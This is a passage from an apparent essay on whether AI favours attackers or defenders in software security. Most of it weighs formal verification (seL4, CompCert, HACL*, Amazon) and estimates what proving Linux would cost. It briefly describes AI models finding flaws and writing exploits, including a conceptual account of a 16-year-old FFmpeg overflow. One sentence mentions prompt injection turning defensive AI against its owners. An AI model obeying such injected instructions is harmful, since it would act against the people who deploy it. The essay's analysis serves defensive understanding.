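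If AI leads programmers to write more code and add 40 flaws a year instead of 20, an owner who finds 90% before release would leave users with about 4 instead of 2. Better searching can offset this only if it improves faster than the number of new flaws grows. Schneier writes that today's AI-written software is generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because models learned from insecure code and partly because many of their users don't understand security. He also expects models to improve, and thinks that AI that finds flaws will make it easier to train AI that avoids them.

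The illustration favours defenders because it assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find each year, whereas in practice the obvious ones are found first. Schneier expects the remaining flaws to be subtle, hard to find and therefore more valuable to attackers, who may use them sparingly to avoid detection, as intelligence agencies do now. Tools that find 90% of flaws this year might find only 30% of the remaining ones next year, unless the tools improve.

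In a footnote, Holley doubts that future models will discover whole new kinds of flaw in Firefox that humans can't understand, because people designed the browser in separate parts that they could reason about. But he worries that if AI writes more of the code, programs could become too complicated for people to follow, and flaws could become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. He therefore wants people to remain able to understand critical software such as browsers and operating systems.

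### What happened with fuzzing

When people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, others worried that attackers would find flaws faster. Carlini and colleagues say that attackers did, but defenders took up fuzzing too, and it became an essential part of securing software. The OSS-Fuzz project now puts substantial resources into finding flaws in important open-source programs. Carlini and colleagues believe that most security tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers, and that language models will do the same. They support the historical claim with the example of fuzzing but give no figures, and their employer sells the model in question.

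Fuzzing did not find every flaw. FFmpeg, which many services use to process video, is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, and Mythos Preview still found a 16-year-old flaw in it. FFmpeg divides each picture into slices and keeps a table of which slice each small block belongs to. The table can hold numbers only up to 65,535, and FFmpeg uses 65,535 to mark blocks that belong to no slice. The counter that numbers the slices can reach 65,535 and beyond. If an attacker builds a picture with 65,536 slices, the last one gets the number 65,535, and FFmpeg treats an empty position as part of that slice. It then writes outside its memory and crashes.

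Ordinary videos have only a few slices per picture, so a fuzzer feeding in random variations is very unlikely to produce a picture with 65,536. Someone reading the code can notice that the two numbers have different limits. Holley makes the more general point that some parts of a program are harder to fuzz than others, which leaves coverage uneven. Carlini and colleagues think this flaw would be hard to exploit. But when they ran Mythos Preview on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz's collection, it took full control of ten fully patched targets.

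The precedent of fuzzing may also overstate how much AI favours defenders. A fuzzer usually produces an input that crashes a program, and an attacker then needs considerable skill to turn the crash into an exploit. Mythos Preview can both find flaws and write exploits for them. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Given Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

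Defenders probably had time to adapt to fuzzing because skilled exploit writers were scarce, and they may have less time now. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly, and that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless".

### What defenders would have to get right

Lohn (2025) is more guarded about the long run in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a CSET policy report. He lists routine work that already overwhelms defenders and that AI could take over, such as tidying old code, adjusting settings and installing updates. He thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if it does this work reliably and defenders can keep pace with faster discovery of flaws and new methods of attack. He calls such an advantage "far from guaranteed".

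If those conditions hold, defenders can also use their control over their own systems to slow attackers down. A login page that accepts ten attempts an hour accepts 240 a day, however fast the attacker's software is. A company can require a person's approval before any program deletes or encrypts important files. Defenders can run large models on their own servers, while an intruder may have to use a small one or send data out slowly enough to avoid setting off an alarm.

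Lohn's recommendations address the ways AI could fail to favour defenders. Because errors hurt defenders more than attackers, he wants AI developers to get more credit for reliability and less for novel abilities. He also wants governments to fund ways to patch systems without restarting them, and provable security, since proofs would matter most if AI became very good at discovering new flaws.

In May 2025 Lohn described layered defences as promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December he was more worried, arguing in an article summarised in CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) that adaptive attackers working on a large scale could break down such defences. If so, defenders would have to rely more on removing flaws.

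Schneier describes, but does not predict, an optimistic future in which AI agents continuously search software for flaws, repair them and share the repairs with everyone who runs the same program. He thinks new software would then favour defenders. This includes what he calls instant software, which an AI writes on demand for one person or organisation. Attackers usually have no copy of such a program to study, and if its user soon deletes it, its flaws disappear too.

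This conflicts with Zhuo and colleagues' argument that cheap exploits will expose unusual software to attack, but both could be right about different programs. An attacker can probe a small firm's public website even if nobody else runs the same code, but not a spreadsheet program that exists for an afternoon on one laptop. Schneier himself expects much instant software to stay in use for a long time, and some of it to end up in shared libraries that attackers can download.

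Schneier is less confident that AI will repair flaws as easily as it finds them, for much the same reasons as Bliss and her co-authors. Like Withers, he also questions whether attackers can turn defensive AI against its owners. One way to do this is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Schneier is not sure that anyone will ever solve this problem.

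Attackers could still deceive a program's users even if it had no flaws left, and Schneier expects them to turn to deception and stolen passwords. The argument that defenders can use up a limited stock of flaws doesn't extend to these attacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave deceptive messages for future work, but their analysis of missile defence suggests why it doesn't. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, so if both sides double their missiles, twice as many get through. Similarly, a filter that stops 99% of fraudulent emails lets through 10 out of 1,000 and 1,000 out of 100,000, and defenders cannot find all the possible emails first.

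## The case that proof can secure systems without advanced AI

Defenders who search for flaws can never be sure they have found them all, but a proof rules out every error that would violate its specification. Gernot Heiser, a professor at UNSW Sydney and one of the creators of the seL4 kernel, argues that people can already produce such proofs for the code that the rest of a system depends on. The evidence is software that people verified without language models, mostly before capable ones existed.

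In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues expect proof to eliminate almost all known classes of attack on software, apart from those that deceive users. They expect any other attacks that remain to be too expensive for anyone but well-funded states.

### What the seL4 team proved

The kernel of an ordinary operating system contains file systems, network code and hardware drivers, and an error in any of them can give an attacker control of the whole machine, as in FreeBSD's file-server module. seL4 is a microkernel, which contains only the code that must run with full control of the hardware, such as the code that passes messages between programs and checks which program may use which memory. Everything else runs as separate programs. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a system of 20 million lines would have 20,000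 to 60,000 bugs, while a kernel of 10,000 lines, roughly the size of seL4, would have 10 to 30. Shrinking the kernel helps a great deal by itself, but commercial microkernels without proofs have still had critical vulnerabilities.

The proofs link four descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification states what a program sees when it asks the kernel to do something. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. Then come the C code, which the team wrote by hand, and the binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. If each name stands for the set of behaviours that the description allows, the team proved that

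binary ⊆ C code ⊆ executable specification ⊆ abstract specification.

Anything true of every behaviour in the abstract specification is then also true of the binary. The kernel cannot overrun a buffer the way FreeBSD's kernel did, because no behaviour in the specification includes an overrun.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that invariants took 80% of the effort in the step from the abstract to the executable specification. Invariants are statements that hold before and after every kernel operation. One is that any reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected kind. The team had to prove that every operation preserves this invariant, and the hard cases were operations that delete objects or reuse their memory.

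For the last step, from C to binary, automatic tools check that the compiler's output means the same as the C code in the proof. The compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably contains bugs, but with this check, the proof doesn't rely on the compiler being correct.

The team also proved three properties of the specification itself. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without permission, confidentiality means that it cannot learn data without permission, and availability means that it cannot take away another program's resources. Programs get permission through capabilities, which are tokens that each give a program certain rights over one object, such as a page of memory. The guarantees are useful only if whoever sets up the system hands out the capabilities sensibly.

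Integrity carries over automatically from a specification to the code that implements it, because it is a condition on each behaviour separately, but confidentiality does not. For example, if a specification allows an operation to return any number, an implementation that always returns another user's PIN would satisfy the specification and still leak the PIN. The seL4 specification left some choices open in this way, and the team spent 18.5 person-months removing them and updating the existing proofs.

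The proofs assume that the hardware behaves as documented, and they don't rule out leaks through timing. As of March 2026, they covered only systems that use a single processor core. Their coverage is still growing. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* has since announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors and a correctness proof, on RISC-V processors, for a version of seL4 that can guarantee processor time to critical tasks.

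### Eleven person-years or twenty

Published figures for the effort behind seL4 differ because they count different work. The breakdown by Klein and colleagues shows where the figures come from:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
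| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Proof of a faster route for messages | 0.4 |
| Integrity and confidentiality proofs | 4.1 |
| Check from C to binary | 2 |
| Describing how a system is configured, with proof | 2 |

Heiser's figure of 11 person-years covers the two correctness proofs specific to seL4. Together with their supporting material, these proofs ran to 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C. The figure of 20 adds the specifications and the nine person-years spent on tools that other projects can reuse. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives about 25 on its website because it also counts design, documentation and programming. None of these figures includes the later proofs, and the whole table adds up to about 31 person-years.

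The kernel and its correctness proof took 22.7 person-years and cost $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high grade of security certification, which gives less assurance than the proof.

Verification seems to take much more work than ordinary engineering. A standard formula estimates that a kernel of this size would take four person-years to write with no special assurance, and seL4 took between five and six times as long. Its developers think they could now write and verify another kernel in eight person-years, only twice the ordinary effort. That forecast comes from the people who invented the method, and presumably assumes a team as experienced as theirs. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on Heiser's blog, finds a factor of two to three by comparing seL4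 with Pistachio, an unverified kernel that another university team wrote in similar circumstances.

The proof found errors that ordinary work had missed. Before the team began verifying the C code, student projects and a port to another type of processor had revealed 16 defects. The verification revealed another 144, mostly typos, misreadings of the specification and places that somebody had forgotten to update.

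Proof also adds work to later changes. A small optimisation that takes a day to write takes two or three days to verify. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year.

### Proving a small core and confining the rest

At $362 a line, verifying an operating system of 20 million lines would cost more than $7 billion. The actual cost would probably be higher, because effort appears to grow faster than the size of the code. The seL4 developers instead verify the kernel and use it to confine everything else.

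The strategy limits what an attacker gains from a flaw but does not remove the flaw. In FreeBSD, the overrun in the file server's code gave the attacker control of the kernel. If the same code ran as a separate program on seL4, the attacker could take over that program and probably read or destroy the files it serves. But if the machine also controlled a pump, the attacker could not reach the pump controller's memory from the file server, because the file server would hold no capability for that memory.

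LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group has built on seL4, divides the remaining code into small parts. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a payment terminal that uses it. The isolation between the terminal's parts depends on the kernel and about 3,100 other lines of code. Errors in another 66,000 lines, mostly network and file code from other projects, cannot break that isolation. The terminal also reuses a Linux graphics driver, which runs inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with its own copy of Linux.

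Each LionsOS component has one job. The network driver for one common chip only translates between the hardware and a standard interface, while other components share the device among programs. The driver has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same chip, and a second-year student wrote it. The group designed these components to be easy to verify. It has not yet verified LionsOS as a whole, but it has used an automatic checker to show that models of the components cannot get stuck waiting for each other.

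### Attacks on a verified helicopter and drone

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this strategy in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which ended in 2017. Researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot (Fisher, *DARPA's HACMS Program*). The helicopter's mission computer ran seL4, which separated critical functions such as flight planning from Linux virtual machines containing older and proprietary software. At the end of each 18-month phase, the developers gave the quadcopter's software to professional attackers from the research firm Draper and the security testing company AIS (Aviation Today, 2016).

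In the most informative test, the attackers started with full administrator control of a Linux virtual machine, as if they had already broken in through the old software. Klein and colleagues report that they could not escape the virtual machine or disrupt the rest of the system. The same people had successfully attacked the original vehicles, so a lack of skill can't explain the result.

However, the test can't show how much of the improvement came from proof. The developers had also redesigned the software, used programming languages that prevent common errors, and generated code automatically from a model of the whole system. A well-designed microkernel without a proof might have withstood the same attacks, although the proof adds assurance about attacks that nobody tried.

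In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, and invited anyone to break into it. Nobody succeeded, the programme's manager said in Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. This is weaker evidence than the earlier tests, because the people best able to break such a system may have stayed away or kept a working attack to themselves.

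### Verified compilers, cryptography and access checks

CompCert, a C compiler developed at the French research institute Inria, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. The best evidence for CompCert comes from outside researchers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote a program that generates random but valid C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If two versions of the same program gave different results, at least one compiler was wrong.

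Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 compiler bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code. In CompCert, the errors were in parts that the proof did not cover. After its developers fixed these, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more wrong code, while the same method kept finding errors in the other compilers' optimisers. This is a more direct test of proof than HACMS, since all the compilers did the same job and underwent the same tests.

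Verified cryptography has reached far more people. HACL* is a library of cryptographic algorithms from Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, and Firefox and Linux include code from it. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, counts 245,000 lines of verified source, from which compilers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. That is fewer than two lines of source, including proofs, per line of finished code, compared with 23 lines of proof per line for seL4. Cryptography is probably easier to verify because its algorithms already have precise mathematical definitions and depend on little other code. Bhargavan, one of the library's developers, says most of its bugs in nine years of use have been in the small unverified parts.

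Amazon uses proof on a larger scale. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2024) describes the program that decides whether to allow each request to Amazon's cloud services, which handles about a billion requests a second. Over four years, the company built a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and deployed it in 2024 without incident. Amazon has also verified hand-optimised arithmetic code in its cryptographic library, including the routines for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature.

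### How fast verified code runs

A proof would have limited value if it made software too slow to use. Speed is a particular concern for microkernels, because programs that would share one large kernel in Linux must constantly exchange messages through a small one.

In 2014 the verified version of seL4 took 227 processor cycles to deliver a short message one way. On the same hardware, OKL4, an unverified kernel with hand-written assembly code, took 206, and the fastest unverified version of seL4 took 188. The verified code was therefore about 10% slower than OKL4 and 21% slower than the fastest unverified seL4. The first fast version of seL4 had taken 224 cycles, partly because it mishandled some rare cases. The proof exposed these mistakes, and the checks needed to fix them raised the time to 259 cycles before further work brought it down again.

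Later comparisons favour seL4. Heiser (2022), in *Security is no excuse for poor performance!*, cites two studies by other groups, which measured a message and its reply between two programs:

| Kernel | 2019 study (cycles) | 2020 study (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 986 | 1,450 |
| Fiasco.OC | 2,717 | 3,057 |
| Zircon (Google) | 8,157 | 8,151 |

The seL4 Foundation's *Performance* claims that seL4 now beats all other microkernels by a factor of 2 to 10 on key benchmarks. The proofs cover only particular configurations, so the code measured on a given processor may not be verified. The comparison with other microkernels also doesn't show whether a complete system can keep up with Linux.

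Heiser and colleagues tested that with LionsOS by sending it network packets, which it had to return immediately. On a small Arm computer with a one-gigabit-per-second connection, Linux needed all of its single processor core to handle about half that rate. LionsOS handled the full rate with about a third of the core to spare. On an Intel machine with a connection ten times as fast, Linux levelled off at 4 gigabits per second, and LionsOS again handled the full rate. Genode, another system made of separate components, reached only about 0.1 gigabits per second on the Arm computer, so dividing a system up can indeed make it much slower.

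These are the developers' own tests of a system that is mostly unverified. They show that a design suited to proof can be fast, but not how fast a fully verified operating system would be. LionsOS also performed worse than Linux when opening and reading more than five small files, because Linux caches the contents of directories and LionsOS does not.

Verification has more clearly limited how quickly seL4 can respond to an urgent signal from hardware. In 2014 the kernel could guarantee a response only within 481 microseconds, although the longest observed delay was 95. Its developers thought they could reduce the guaranteed limit to about 60 microseconds if they gave up verification, close to the 41 they calculated for QNX, a commercial system. They would have had to let the kernel interrupt its own longer operations, and each point where it could do so would have required further invariants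 that were hard to prove. A limit of half a millisecond is acceptable for many, but not all, machines that must react on time.

Programs compiled with CompCert also run somewhat slower than those compiled with GCC, a standard compiler. In tests by CompCert's developers, they were about 10% slower when GCC used light optimisation and about 20% slower when it used heavy optimisation. Proving each optimisation correct takes work, so CompCert has fewer of them.

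Amazon's verified programs are faster than those they replaced. The company reports that the new authorization program was three times as fast, and that its verified RSA code raised the number of signatures per second by between 33% and 94% on one of its processors. Proof lets engineers make aggressive optimisations that would otherwise risk an error in code every customer depends on. It doesn't speed up a program by itself, and any rewrite might have brought some of the gain. Verified code can be about as fast as ordinary code, and sometimes faster, when its developers have the resources to verify the optimisations too.

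### Why so few systems use it

Critics can point out that these successes are small, specialised and seldom adopted, and Heiser and colleagues concede much of this. They write that more than a decade after the proof, seL4 "is not widely deployed", and that several companies and agencies seem to have abandoned projects based on it within a few years. Some of the researchers behind HACL* also built miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. It covered a much larger task than a single algorithm, but it remained mainly a research project while the major browsers kept their unverified implementations.

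Heiser replies that seL4 was hard to use for reasons that have little to do with proof. It comes with no file system, networking or drivers, and he calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Most successful users either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates from their university. LionsOS and the commercial Kry10 OS now supply many of the missing parts.

The Chinese carmaker NIO uses seL4, a formally verified microkernel, in mass-produced cars. According to Qu (2024), *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles*, the team grew from two or three people in 2021 to about 40, who had to write memory, file and network services themselves. Qu says a shortage of developers with microkernel experience remains a problem. The resulting software controls body functions in the ONVO L60, which went into mass production in September 2024. ONVO had delivered 68,707 of these cars by the end of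 September 2025, according to CnEVPost's *Nio sub-brand Onvo reaches 100,000th car production milestone*. Qu also gives a figure of more than 600,000 vehicles, but it covers every version of NIO's software, most of which does not involve seL4.

HACL* and Amazon's authorization program spread much more easily than seL4. Each replaced one component of an existing product and kept the same interfaces to the rest, so users didn't have to learn anything or know about the change. A new kernel requires its buyer to rebuild the system on top of it. This suggests that adoption depends heavily on how well a verified component fits into existing software, and that poor uptake of seL4 is weak evidence against proof itself.

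Regulation has also discouraged buyers. According to a panel description in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), authorities won't require formal verification until its tools and workforce mature, but nobody will pay to develop them until authorities create a market. June Andronick, one of the leaders of the seL4 proofs, found that the draft European security standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification, so the maker of a verified system would have had to produce additional, weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. The drafters have accepted her three proposals to add it, though the standard isn't final. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10 puts more of the blame on his own field for promising too much, building tools that are painful to use and keeping its work in the laboratory.

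The objection that these successes are specialised remains unanswered. LionsOS is for devices such as cars and industrial controllers, whose designers know in advance which components they will need. Heiser and colleagues do not yet aim it at cloud servers or smartphones, and "certainly not laptops". Confinement also protects most when the valuable part of a system is small and separate. A helicopter's flight controls have little need to rely on its camera software, but the part of a browser that displays a bank's website must be able to read the customer's account. However well the kernel confines that part, an attacker who controls it can read the account too.

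The next test is whether people can verify a whole operating system for such devices, even if not for laptops. Heiser says early trials with automatic tools suggest that proofs of LionsOS's small components are feasible, because seL4 enforces the boundaries between them and each can have its own proof. He expects the verification to be complete in 2027.

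## The case that proof needs advanced AI to cover most software

Even a fully verified LionsOS would serve only devices with a fixed job, but most people depend on far larger programs. Linux has about 40 million lines of code and the Chrome browser about 50 million. A Strange Attractor's essay on verification and cyber resilience argues that verifying software of this size requires much better AI, because the effort appears to grow with the square of the amount of code. A program ten times as long would then take a hundred times as much effort.

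### How the work grows

The length of a proof depends more on the length of the specification than on the length of the code. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Heiser's blog, illustrates this with a function that sorts a list of numbers. A first specification might require only that the output has the same length as the input and is in increasing order. A function that ignores the input numbers and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Requiring every output number to appear in the input excludes that function, but still allows [0, 0, 1] as the answer for [1, 0, 1]. A full specification must also say that each number occurs equally often in both lists. Each added condition makes the proof longer, even though the code stays the same.

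The claim about squares combines three studies, each with some of seL4's verifiers among its authors. Trustworthy Systems reported in 2013 that lines of specification correlate with lines of code. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, compared nine projects connected with seL4 and found that effort rises in proportion to lines of proof. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas, the smaller statements from which people build a long proof. They found that the length of a lemma's proof rises with the square of the size of its statement. Together these suggest that

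effort ∝ proof ∝ specification² ∝ code².

The middle step is the weakest, because Matichuk and colleagues measured single lemmas, not whole projects. Suppose a program needs 100 lemmas of size 10, and the number of lines in each proof is the square of the lemma's size, so the proofs total 10,000 lines. A program twice as long might need 200 lemmas of size 10, which would double the total, or 100 lemmas of size 20, which would quadruple it. The second case is more likely when every part of the program can affect every other part, because each lemma then has to cover more parts.

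Klein and colleagues also report that the quadratic pattern was usually much weaker until the researchers stopped counting definitions that appeared in a lemma's statement but not in its proof. Other researchers later checked about 200 collections of proofs from a public archive and found that the pattern fitted only about 50 well, although it fitted proofs about software best. There is little evidence for the other two steps beyond seL4. Companies that sell proofs don't seem to have better data. *Please measure verification burden* describes their estimates as "unprincipled anecdotes and massive confidence intervals on napkins".

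Heiser's blog post also gives figures, in thousands of lines, for six verified systems. The last column is calculated from those figures and would be constant if one quadratic rule fit all six systems.

| System | How people proved it | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Mostly by hand | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | Mostly by hand | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 48 |
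| SeKVM | Mostly by hand | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | Automatic tools | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 2.7 |
| Unnamed system | Automatic tools | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.1 |
| Smaller unnamed system | Automatic tools | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 14 |

The last column varies more than twentyfold, and six systems are too few to establish a rule. Proof effort probably grows faster than code size in tightly connected software, but nobody knows how much faster.

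### The price of proving Linux

The seL4 team thinks it could now verify a kernel of about 10,000 lines in 8 person-years. Linux is 4,000 times as long, so under the quadratic rule it would take

8 × 4,000² = 128 million person-years.

A 2008 estimate put the work of writing the Linux kernel, at its size then, at 7,500 person-years. The estimated effort to verify Linux depends heavily on how proof effort grows with code size. If effort grew with code size to the power of 1.5 instead of 2, verification would take about 2 million person-years. If it grew in proportion to code size, it would take 32,000.

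Dividing the program into parts has a similar effect. If engineers could split Linux into 4,000 independent modules of 10,000 lines, each would take 8 person-years and the total would again be 32,000. The table shows some intermediate cases. Its last column shows how much faster people or machines would have to work than the seL4 team to finish within 7,500 person-years, which A Strange Attractor treats as the limit for a major effort.

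| Independent modules | Lines in each | Person-years in total | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 million | 128 million | about 17,000 times |
| 40 | 1 million | 3.2 million | about 430 times |
| 400 | 100,000 | 320,000 | about 43 times |
| 4,000 | 10,000 | 32,000 | about 4 times |

On these assumptions, how capable the AI has to be depends mostly on how well the software divides.

Heiser calls the full saving "highly optimistic". The modules' specifications would almost certainly be longer in total than a single specification of the whole, and someone would also have to prove that the modules work together as intended. Real modules also differ in size, and one large part that cannot be divided can cancel most of the saving. If 39 million lines of Linux divided evenly into 3,900 modules but the last million lines could not be divided, verifying the modules would take 31,200 person-years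 and verifying the last million lines would take 80,000.

seL4 itself would not divide. Almost everything in it depends on everything else, so much of the proof concerned invariants of the whole kernel. Linux has many more separate functions, but they run in one shared memory, and a proof about one has to rule out stray writes from all the others. Running each function as an isolated program on seL4 would remove that obligation. It would also mean writing a different operating system.

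Better programming languages can reduce the work of proof without any AI. Klein and colleagues designed a language called Cogent, whose compiler automatically proves that the C code it generates matches the source. They used it to write a file system and verified two of its main operations. This took about 0.69 person-months per 100 lines, compared with 1.65 for seL4, partly because Cogent's rules already guaranteed that objects in memory did not overlap. The file system's proof was incomplete, so the real reduction may be smaller. Even the full 2.4-fold reduction would hardly help if Linux had to be verified as a whole, though it would help a great deal if Linux were divided into 4,000 neat modules.

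Other software can take much less effort to verify than a kernel. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022) reports that verifying thousands of lines of highly optimised cryptographic code usually takes months of effort. At the seL4 kernel's rate, a thousand lines would take 16.5 person-months. Estimates based on seL4 may therefore be too high for simpler programs.

### What faster proving would bring within reach

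A Strange Attractor also turns the calculation round and asks how large a program 7,500 person-years could cover. It uses seL4's original 20 person-years for this, although it used 8 for Linux. If AI makes the work *s* times faster, the quadratic rule gives

largest program = 10,000 × √(7,500 × *s* / 20) lines.

| Speed-up from AI | The essay's estimate | Formula with 20 person-years | Formula with 8 person-years |
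|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 lines | 194,000 | 306,000 |
| 10 times | 500,000 lines | 612,000 | 968,000 |
| 100 times | 1 million lines | 1.9 million | 3.1 million |

The essay gives only order-of-magnitude estimates, and they are lower than its own formula implies, by about half in two of the three cases. Correcting them doesn't change the conclusion. Under a quadratic rule, a hundredfold speed-up makes the largest feasible program only ten times as long, which still leaves Linux and Chrome far out of reach.

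Much smaller programs also matter, because many products include them. The essay suggests zlib, a compression library of 55,000 lines, and SQLite, a database of 156,000 lines that runs in phones and browsers. With a tenfold speed-up, the formula gives about 60 person-years to prove zlib and 490 to prove SQLite, excluding the work of writing the specifications.

A Strange Attractor gives 3 to 10 times as the most plausible speed-up over the next few years, unless somebody makes a major effort to accelerate verification. In mathematics competitions, AI had solved problems in about a hundredth of the time allowed to people. In ordinary programming, one study found a 56% speed-up and another a 19% slowdown. Those results come from older models. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* claims a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification, which in the formula would allow about 3.6 million lines to be verified,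 a little under a tenth of Linux. This is the company's figure for its own project, and the speed-up may not carry over to software that is messier or harder to specify.

### When a proof is worth its price

Living with bugs has usually been cheaper than proving software correct, and Kleppmann suggests this is partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. A developer may therefore decline to pay for a proof even when it would be worth the money overall.

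Suppose a program's flaws would cause $10 million in total losses, of which the developer would bear $500,000, and a proof that prevented them would cost $2 million. The proof would save $8 million overall, but the developer would lose $1.5 million by paying for it. If AI cut the price to $400,000, the developer would gain $100,000 by buying the proof. Cheaper proofs can therefore overcome this problem if the price falls below the developer's share of the losses, so the price has to fall further when that share is smaller.

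Kleppmann expects AI to cause such a fall. He also expects it to increase demand for proofs, because people can't carefully review all the code that AI writes. He would rather have the AI prove that its code is correct.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders will lose if their only plan is to find and repair flaws faster than attackers can use them. It cites Mozilla's repair of 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois, which does formal verification and so has a commercial interest in this advice, wants defenders to prove critical parts of software correct before release, starting with those that isolate memory, control access or protect secrets with cryptography. It agrees that the cost has usually been prohibitive but says AI now makes proof practical on a larger scale. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity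 for AI and Formal Verification* similarly says that AI could make verification widespread in "years not decades".

Mozilla's hundreds of repairs in a month could mean that defenders are working through a limited number of flaws, so the figure doesn't by itself show that patching is hopeless. Galois makes a better argument, that a proof covers flaws nobody has found yet. But it goes too far in calling proving a system correct "the last patch you need", because developers keep changing their programs, and one small change to seL4 forced the team to rework 17% of the proof. For software that changes every week, AI would have to make proofs easy to repair as well as easy to write.

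### Designing for proof from the start

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro went beyond verifying existing software and proposed that very capable AI should design new systems that come with proofs that they meet requirements set by people. Nobody would need to understand or trust the AI that produced a design, because a simple checker could confirm the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro called this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.

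The proposal includes hardware. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. He thinks attackers are beating human-designed defences and that only AI combined with formal methods can solve the problem. Ideally, this would produce chips that provably behave as their digital design requires.

Andrew Dickson replied to this line of work in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs apply to systems with complete, exact rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even if they had such rules, nobody could measure the state of the world accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about what an AI would do in it. He concluded that people should be extremely sceptical that proof would protect against major threats from AI in the near term.

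Dickson's objection is much weaker against proofs about ordinary software. A programming language can have exact rules, and proving that a function stays inside its buffer doesn't require a model of biology. His objection partly applies to Rowhammer, because a proof about a chip is only as reliable as its model of how the memory cells behave.

Tegmark and Omohundro's idea of designing for proof could also greatly reduce the work of verification. Designers can divide a new system into small, isolated modules, which would save far more work than making verification ten or a hundred times faster. But this would not secure software already in use, such as Linux and Chrome, until somebody replaced it.

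### Would current AI be enough?

Even if verifying most software by hand is too expensive, automating the work may not require AI well beyond current models. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so even an unreliable model is useful if repeated attempts are cheap enough.

If each attempt at a lemma costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a valid proof costs *c*/*p* on average. At 50 cents per attempt and a 2% success rate, that is 50 attempts and $25. Unlike a faulty patch, a failed proof wastes only the price of the attempt. The checker can accept each lemma separately, so a proof with 1,000 such lemmas would take about 50,000 attempts and cost about $25,000. The chance of getting all 1,000 right in a single attempt would be practically zero.

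This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that never produces the right invariant will fail however many attempts it makes, and invariants took most of the effort in one of the main steps of the seL4 proof. Somebody also has to divide the theorem into suitable lemmas. A theorem can be hard to prove even if it is short, and Klein and colleagues note that Fermat's Last Theorem is simple to state but took centuries to prove. In December 2025 Kleppmann wrote that an expert still had to guide the AI, though he expected full automation within a few years. If large programs regularly need ideas that current models can't produce, verifying them requires more advanced AI.

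If current models can produce the ideas, the remaining obstacle is price. Suppose AI could do a person-year of proof work for $1,000. Verifying Linux would then cost $128 billion as a single piece, or $32 million as 4,000 independent modules. If the price of a given capability kept falling at least tenfold a year, as Withers reported, verifying it as a single piece would cost at most $1.28 billion after two years, even if the models became no more capable.

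People can also choose to prove less. If the quadratic rule holds, a specification one-tenth as long takes one-hundredth of the work. For example, a proof that a program never misuses memory would not rule out many other errors, but it would rule out the kind of flaw that, according to A Strange Attractor, accounts for 70% of security vulnerabilities. The saving could be much smaller in practice, because proving memory safety for C code can require many invariants that aren't in the short specification.

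### What to specify, and who pays

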